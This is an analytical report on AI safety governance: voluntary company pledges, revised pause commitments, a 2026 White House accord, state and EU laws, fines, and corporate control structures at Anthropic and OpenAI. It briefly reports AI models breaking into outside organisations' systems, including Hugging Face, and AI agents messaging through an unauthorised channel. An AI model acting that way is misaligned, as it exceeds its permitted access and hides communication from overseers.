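The score can also be too high. If one company had two employees attack a model for a weekend and wrote a blog post about it, while another hired 50 specialists for three months and published nothing, the first would probably get the point for red-teaming and the second would not.

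Companies kept some promises minimally. A year after the first signings, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. But these bounties excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said the commitment was worded so vaguely that even such a bounty arguably complied. The article also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of its GPT-4o model into a single week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

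The scores also can't show what difference the commitments made, since OpenAI might have earned its 25 points without signing anything. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report, six months after signing, what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway.

The July 2023 wording also covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals had promised very little. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

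### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that company leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. This evidence comes from a departing manager and unnamed sources. Their accounts agree, but OpenAI had set up no way for outsiders to check.

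Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team might have received much less than a fifth of the company's computing power. The promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, and included no yearly schedule. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it could have given the team five units a year for four years, or all 20 in the last year. If its total had grown to 1,000 units by that last year, those 20 units would have been 2% of it.

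The promise was also weak because the computing power was to go to a team of OpenAI's own employees. Even if the promise had been better worded, OpenAI could have ended its obligation by disbanding that team.

### Promises to stop, and how they changed

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

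Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and by the end of 2025 there were twelve. The summit probably helped, since it gave companies a deadline and a list of what the frameworks should contain. But in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, still had no published framework. It also urged the French developer Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

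Companies that did publish frameworks have since changed what they promise about stopping. The table paraphrases earlier and later versions from three developers.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind (2023) | To delay development if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe (February 2026) |
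| OpenAI | To develop no further any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards (2023) | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | To put development or deployment on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards were not ready in time (2024) | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones (2025) |

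Anthropic justified its revision by arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests had proved less decisive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, it added, such as security against hackers working for a major state, might be beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals.

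The argument about rivals is serious, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to stop alone matters only when others carry on, so an exception for that case removes most of what the company had promised. OpenAI's exception is narrower than it may appear, because the company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than its rival's.

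Revising a pledge openly still has some value. If Anthropic would have broken its 2023 promise when the time came, legislators and customers were better off learning this in February 2026 than during an emergency. The revision also made clear that getting a developer to stop would require an agreement among companies or a law.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under the same verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

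### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The retreat from promises to pause was among the main findings of the July 2026 index. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey it sent to each one, and sorted it into 37 indicators across six areas. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in each area. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

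Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the area the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that could threaten humanity, the best grade was a D+.

The index listed Meta alongside the three developers in the table above on promises to pause, and reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They also found that a company's leaders could often overrule its safety process. For example, OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and it was unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release if its executives objected.

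The institute's campaigning affects the index's criteria. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could have excellent safety practices and still think a ban was bad policy. Another indicator is whether a company took part in the institute's survey.

The five companies that answered the survey also had the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade by giving reviewers more evidence of what it does. Mistral did not answer, so its F may partly reflect what reviewers could not see. It would also have lost marks because its leadership plays down extreme risks, which Mistral could reasonably regard as a difference of opinion rather than negligence. Outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed because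 the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

These objections weaken the grades much more than the finding about promises to pause. Anyone can check that finding by comparing two versions of a framework.

### The White House accord

Several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems before President Trump and six executives signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. The executives represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the new ones.

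Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies and a White House task force agreed on some, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

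| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
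| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from everyone above | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them. Anthropic had already committed to third-party audits, and OpenAI had agreed to a pilot with Apollo Research. Companies like these might meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by renaming an existing arrangement.

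The dates also apply only to the start of the work. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing it. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little access for a year, and still have met the deadline.

All six companies except xAI had made some of these promises before. In 2023 they agreed to internal and external red-teaming for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the new controls cover much the same dangers. The new elements are the board committee and the internal team responsible for checking that problems get fixed.

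That team will need real power. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the problem, but no one who could make the executives listen.

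### What people made of the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. This is difficult, but the British government's testers already do it, and the accord itself relies on external auditors.

Others in the administration were also pleased. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Outside government, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called the framework in many ways a positive step, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI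 unanswered. Londono's employer, the Cato Institute, generally favours light regulation.

Two signatories, Amodei and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, were more guarded and called the accord a start. Its text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

Critics doubted that the pledge would change much. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Duball noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcement.

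In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects to the auditing and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment, so she would benefit from formal rules about who may carry it out. But her question is a good one, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses it, pays it and decides whether to rehire it.

The accord has the same weaknesses when judged by the four questions from the previous section. Any of the companies could release itself by no longer complying. Auditors might detect a breach, but they report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may never hear of it. The accord also rests on the personal signatures of six executives and a president whose term ends in January 2029.

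The consequences of breaching the accord are unclear. It contains no penalty, but the government has other ways to hurt an AI company. In June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the model suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security. In October the White House task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A developer might therefore comply to avoid angering the president. That could work well for as long as he cares about AI safety, but it gives a company as much reason to please him in other ways as to make its models safe.

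### What a pledge can do without a penalty

Companies continue to sign voluntary pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed to ten principles for developing AI responsibly, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Given the record so far, a reader might question the value of asking for another pledge.

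One reason governments seek voluntary pledges is that they can get them faster than they can pass laws. The White House obtained pledges from the first seven companies in July 2023, and three years later Congress still had not agreed on a general law for frontier AI. Pledges can also remain in place after the government that asked for them leaves office. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the 2023 commitments remained because they were the companies' own promises, which he could not repeal. The companies had stated that they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

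A lasting pledge is less useful if nobody checks whether companies keep it. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so academics and journalists did it. They could do so only because the commitments were written down. For example, they could show that 11 of 16 companies had published no evidence of keeping their promise to protect model weights.

Pledges can also change what people regard as normal. In early 2023 no AI company had a safety framework. By July 2026, reviewers could mark a company down for lacking one. A safety researcher at such a company can now point to a dozen competitors that have one when asking managers for a framework.

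A pledge risks taking the place of something stronger. Wang and colleagues warned that a company can sign, change nothing, and still appear to have taken significant action. A signing ceremony can also let politicians appear to have dealt with a problem. Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Congress had reached an impasse before anyone signed, so it is hard to know whether it would have acted without the accord.

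Supporters of the 2023 commitments told Transformer that pledges let policymakers see how possible policies work in practice. Drafters can also learn from the pledges' faults. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state exactly what would count as keeping them, apply only to companies they suit, and let the public verify the results. By those standards, the accord is better targeted than its predecessor, and the December dates make it more precise. But words such as "robust" remain open to interpretation, and the public still has no assured way to see what the auditors find.

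Safety frameworks have moved further from voluntary pledge to legal requirement than any other commitment. Anthropic voluntarily published the first one in September 2023, and in May 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to write their own. When California legislators regulated frontier developers in 2025, they could therefore require a document that most of those companies already had, and make it unlawful for a company not to follow its own framework.

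## Laws that turn promises into duties

California's legislators let each large AI developer write its own safety rules and made it unlawful to break them. A legislature could instead order every frontier developer to examine a sample of each model's activity once a week, but it can't be sure that weekly checks are frequent enough or will still make sense in two years. Developers can judge this better, but without a legal duty they can drop a promise once it becomes inconvenient.

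If a company's framework promises that staff will examine a sample every week and they don't, the Attorney General can now sue the company. The court would only have to decide whether the company did what it had written, not whether weekly checks are a good idea. Before the law, the company risked bad publicity if anyone found out.

The drawback is that these laws make precise promises risky. A company that promises weekly checks breaks the law if it misses one, but a violation is hard to prove if the company only promised to check "as appropriate". Lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording, and little in the law prevents it. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but an analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

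### California's law, duty by duty

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which the state enacted on 29 September 2025. Operations used in any later fine-tuning of a model count toward the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law classes developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue as "large" and gives them extra duties.

| Duty or penalty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
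|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and give them an anonymous channel |
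| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the clause that sets the fine applies only to large developers.

The framework must address ten topics, including the company's danger thresholds, its security for unreleased weights, its use of outside evaluators, and risks from using its own models internally. These topics all concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition excludes gradual harms, such as an AI tutor slowly making a million children worse at writing.

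A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 apparently injured nobody, so the law probably didn't require the companies to report most of them. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

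The 15-day reporting deadline also runs from discovery. Anthropic learned in August of something its model had done in January. If the incident had met the definition, a report in August would still have been on time. A developer that looks less carefully will have less to report, although its framework must describe how it identifies incidents.

Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could then learn about a dangerous model months before its release.

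The ban on false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. It isn't limited to official documents, so it seems to cover interviews and blog posts too. A developer has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee reasonably believes that her company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, she can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for it. If it fires her and she sues, she has to show only that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. An engineer without such duties who notices the same danger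 must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The public will see little of the information the state receives. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, though they must keep the originals for five years. California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports or the internal-use summaries, but the Office must publish anonymous totals each year, starting in 2027.

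### Changing the framework

A company can delete its weekly check without anyone's approval if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so "our main rival has stopped checking" would probably be enough. The Attorney General could act if that claim were false, but apparently not if it were only a poor reason.

The law still rules out some evasions. A company can't quietly stop the checks while leaving the promise on its website, or excuse checks it has already missed by rewriting the framework later. Critics can also compare a dated record with the company's test results, which may show that it dropped a rule just as a model was about to break it.

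A developer's framework must also describe how it makes updates, so the developer could use it to limit its own future changes. For example, if the framework said that no revision would apply to a model already in training, the developer would have a legal duty to follow that rule too. A court would have to decide whether the developer could avoid this duty by deleting the rule first.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that an agency should be able to set minimum standards and hold companies to them. The agency could then forbid a company from checking less than once a week, however good the company's justification. But it would have to know what the minimum should be, the problem California's legislators were trying to avoid.

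### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put the law into practice. Its title comes from an approach set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check that evidence.

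Ziosi and her co-authors observe that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, as models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases. They think California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort serious incident reports from trivial ones. They also want the government to get enough information on serious incidents, and they want more capacity to evaluate models and a plan for AI that can fully automate AI research.

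A year after enactment, most of the "verify" half is still not in place. This doesn't mean the law has failed, since the state hasn't yet published its first annual totals and nobody outside the government can say how many incidents companies have reported. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers at OpenAI, and another writer at the office that receives the incident reports.

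### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than California's law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could then have judged the release itself, even if the company's framework allowed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to change it. The amended law follows California's approach, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendment also cut the maximum fines, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from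 $30 million. New York made these changes before the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

It is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they can't delay by refusing to reach a conclusion. The state's financial regulator gets a new office that can write detailed rules, which California's emergency office mostly can't do. Large developers must share the office's running costs, which should make it less dependent on yearly budgets than the federal testing centre.

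Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

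An auditor could find the missing weeks in March even if California's Attorney General never heard about them. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor compares the company with standards the company set itself. A company that had promised very little could therefore pass easily.

### Duties that a company cannot edit

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places some duties directly on companies. If a developer deletes a weekly check from its framework, it must still control the risk the check was meant to address.

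The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including software that marks exams or screens job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The supplier of such a system must follow a written plan for "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases, such as a death. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short, since a company that keeps logs for only six months cannot use them to check what its system did seven months earlier.

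Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was a real difficulty, but the delay means that a school buying exam-marking software today can't count on its supplier being legally required to monitor how it performs.

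The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and were not part of that delay. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to comply with the EU's AI Act, and companies can show that they comply by following it. Its safety chapter includes a framework requirement much like California's, but its incident rules are broader. A developer has five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act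 and show in some other way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The power to order a withdrawal is much stronger than anything in the three state laws, but using it would also cut off every European business that relied on the model.

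### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The table applies the same rate to other fines. For the EU, it assumes a full year at that rate, or $68 billion, and the maximum fine for general-purpose models, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
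|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, a later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| New York, a later violation, before the amendment | $30 million | 4 hours |
| European Union | $2.04 billion | 11 days |

A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company, so legislators don't have to keep raising it. But the EU uses the previous year's turnover, so the fine lags behind the size of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Four quarters like Anthropic's third quarter of 2025 would add up to $5.6 billion. A fine of 3% of that would be $168 million, or about 22 hours of the company's current turnover.

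Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose reporting an incident takes $20,000 of staff time and the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering a hidden incident. The expected fine in California is then up to $100,000, so reporting is cheaper. The reports are also confidential, which helps because a company that reports an incident need not fear immediate press coverage.

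If holding back a model for a month cost a developer 1% of a quarter's revenue, it would lose $170 million. A $1 million fine would not change its decision to release the model, even if it were certain to be caught. California's fine is "per violation", and a court might count each missed check or misleading statement separately, but it would take 170 violations at the maximum fine to match the cost of the delay.

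Other consequences may matter more than the fine. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could help injured people sue it for negligence, and the damages might not be capped as the fine is. Investors could sue if they bought shares because of false statements about safety. Hospitals and government departments might cancel contracts. Staff who joined because they cared about safety might leave or become witnesses. These penalties all depend on someone proving a breach in public. Companies are more willing to report when the state keeps their reports secret, but that secrecy makes a breach harder for others to prove.

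### The federal contest

Laws in California, New York and Illinois can influence the whole country's AI industry. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois), and a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for them. But the federal government can override state laws, and some federal officials want it to.

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and has called on Congress to override them. His order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to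 override them.

The three states' laws for frontier developers are very similar. For example, a company that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours meets both California's deadline and New York's. For these developers, that similarity weakens the usual argument for a single federal law, which is that companies can't be expected to follow fifty different ones (Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork").

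What would replace the state laws matters more, because a federal law that overrode them without replacing them would leave only companies' voluntary promises. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators had a draft in September 2026 that would have overridden the state laws, but would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Someone who thinks California's law is too weak could reasonably accept that trade.

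Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Few contested bills have unanimous support, so the objection doesn't show how a vote would have gone.

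### Florida's request

A state can sue an AI developer without a special AI law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's general law against deceptive and unfair business practices, among other grounds. The suit seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is a hundredth of California's maximum, but if a court counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers could bring penalties of up to $10 billion.

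A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). A company that defies an injunction is in contempt of court, so it can't simply pay $1 million and carry on.

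In its motion, Florida cites break-ins by OpenAI's models and the company's calls for restraint, arguing that "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But Florida's order would bind only OpenAI, while the company had endorsed a slowdown that would bind its rivals too. A company spokesman made the same point in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), asking for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

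OpenAI had also recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The injunction would prevent the company from ending that pause on its own. But the judge would have to decide which safeguards were good enough, using a consumer-protection law that legislators did not write for that purpose.

### Whether it is too early for binding rules

Opponents of early regulation argue that legislators will make mistakes because nobody yet understands the technology well. California may have made one by setting its law's threshold at 10^26 computing operations. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026 could then be matched in 2028 by one trained with 10^26, and the newer model's developer would fall outside the law even though its model was equally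 dangerous. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

A mistaken rule can also last, because companies that have hired compliance staff and auditors that have built a business around it have reasons to defend it. Large companies may come to favor a rule that burdens their smaller rivals more. A $2 million yearly audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.003% for one that earns $68 billion. Audits may also expose trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised that objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a federal bill, according to ArcaMax.

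These are good arguments against writing detailed technical requirements into law, but they are much less convincing against duties to publish, report and tell the truth. A useless reporting rule would waste some of companies' staff time, but without any reporting rule, legislators may still lack the evidence that opponents say they should wait for. The smallest companies are mostly exempt already, since few can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

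Waiting to legislate also causes a longer delay than it seems to, because laws often take effect well after they pass. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and the law will apply from January 2027. A state that first acted in response to the 2026 break-ins and moved at the same pace would not have a law in force until 2028.

The hardest case is a power to block a model. Officials who use it wrongly could deprive patients of a useful medical system, but without it, a company could release a model that nobody can recall. Legislators might reduce the first risk by requiring officials to give reasons, allowing a quick appeal, and making the power expire unless the legislature renews it.

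Legislators can repeal or weaken the laws that turn safety promises into duties. New York cut its fines by 90% before they applied, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI six days before they were due to take effect. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A law is still harder to abandon than a company's safety framework, because a legislature has to hold a public vote, while managers can rewrite a framework in an afternoon. But a government could find the votes quickly if it came to see safety rules as a handicap in a race with China.

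## Ways to bind a company or a state for many years

Supporters of a promise about AI can make it outlast changes in law and management by giving control of it to people who have no reason to drop it, or by setting aside money for it before anyone is tempted to spend the money on something else.

### Control over a company's board

Since 2023, Anthropic has tried giving up some control to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of stock that carries no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority is four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

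The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Investors who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026 therefore can't outvote the founders. The founders can't normally choose the Trust's four directors.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions, but other accounts suggest it could do so only through its directors. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to either persuade those directors to oppose the release or replace them.

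The Trust can lose its board majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still vacant on 7 October. That left the Trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

It is hard to tell who could abolish the Trust, because its governing agreement was not public in October. Fortune (2026) reported before the share sale that a supermajority of investors could apparently end the arrangement. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if employees agreed. If he is right, the managers whom the Trust is supposed to restrain could help to remove it.

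OpenAI's arrangement gives an outside body, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, more explicit power over safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms under which the Foundation controls the company. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell most of its business. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

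According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. But the group found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, AI agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the messages in time to act.

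Most of the Foundation's directors also have a conflict of interest. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

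The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the Foundation did its job by halting a model, and this lowered the value of those interests by a tenth, it would lose $16.7 billion.

| Question | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
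| Who can release the company? | Apparently the founders and employees together | The Foundation's board, which must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice of major changes |
| Who would detect a breach? | The Trust's directors, if managers keep them informed | The safety committee, if managers keep it informed, and perhaps the Attorney General |
| What would a breach cost? | Managers could lose their jobs | Managers could lose their jobs, and the Attorney General could go to court |
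| Does it outlast its authors? | Yes, unless someone abolishes the Trust | Yes, while the Foundation keeps its special shares |

OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal power can achieve little without the support of employees and investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, but directors who stopped a valuable model for safety reasons might face the same pressure.

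Foundations can nevertheless control companies for a very long time. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it still holds a majority of the votes in Carlsberg. The Danish academy of sciences chooses the foundation's directors, so neither the company nor the sitting directors pick new ones. In 2007 the foundation dropped its rule that it must own most of the shares so that the company could raise money to expand, but it kept most of the votes. The foundation has never had to use its control to stop Carlsberg from brewing, the company's main business.

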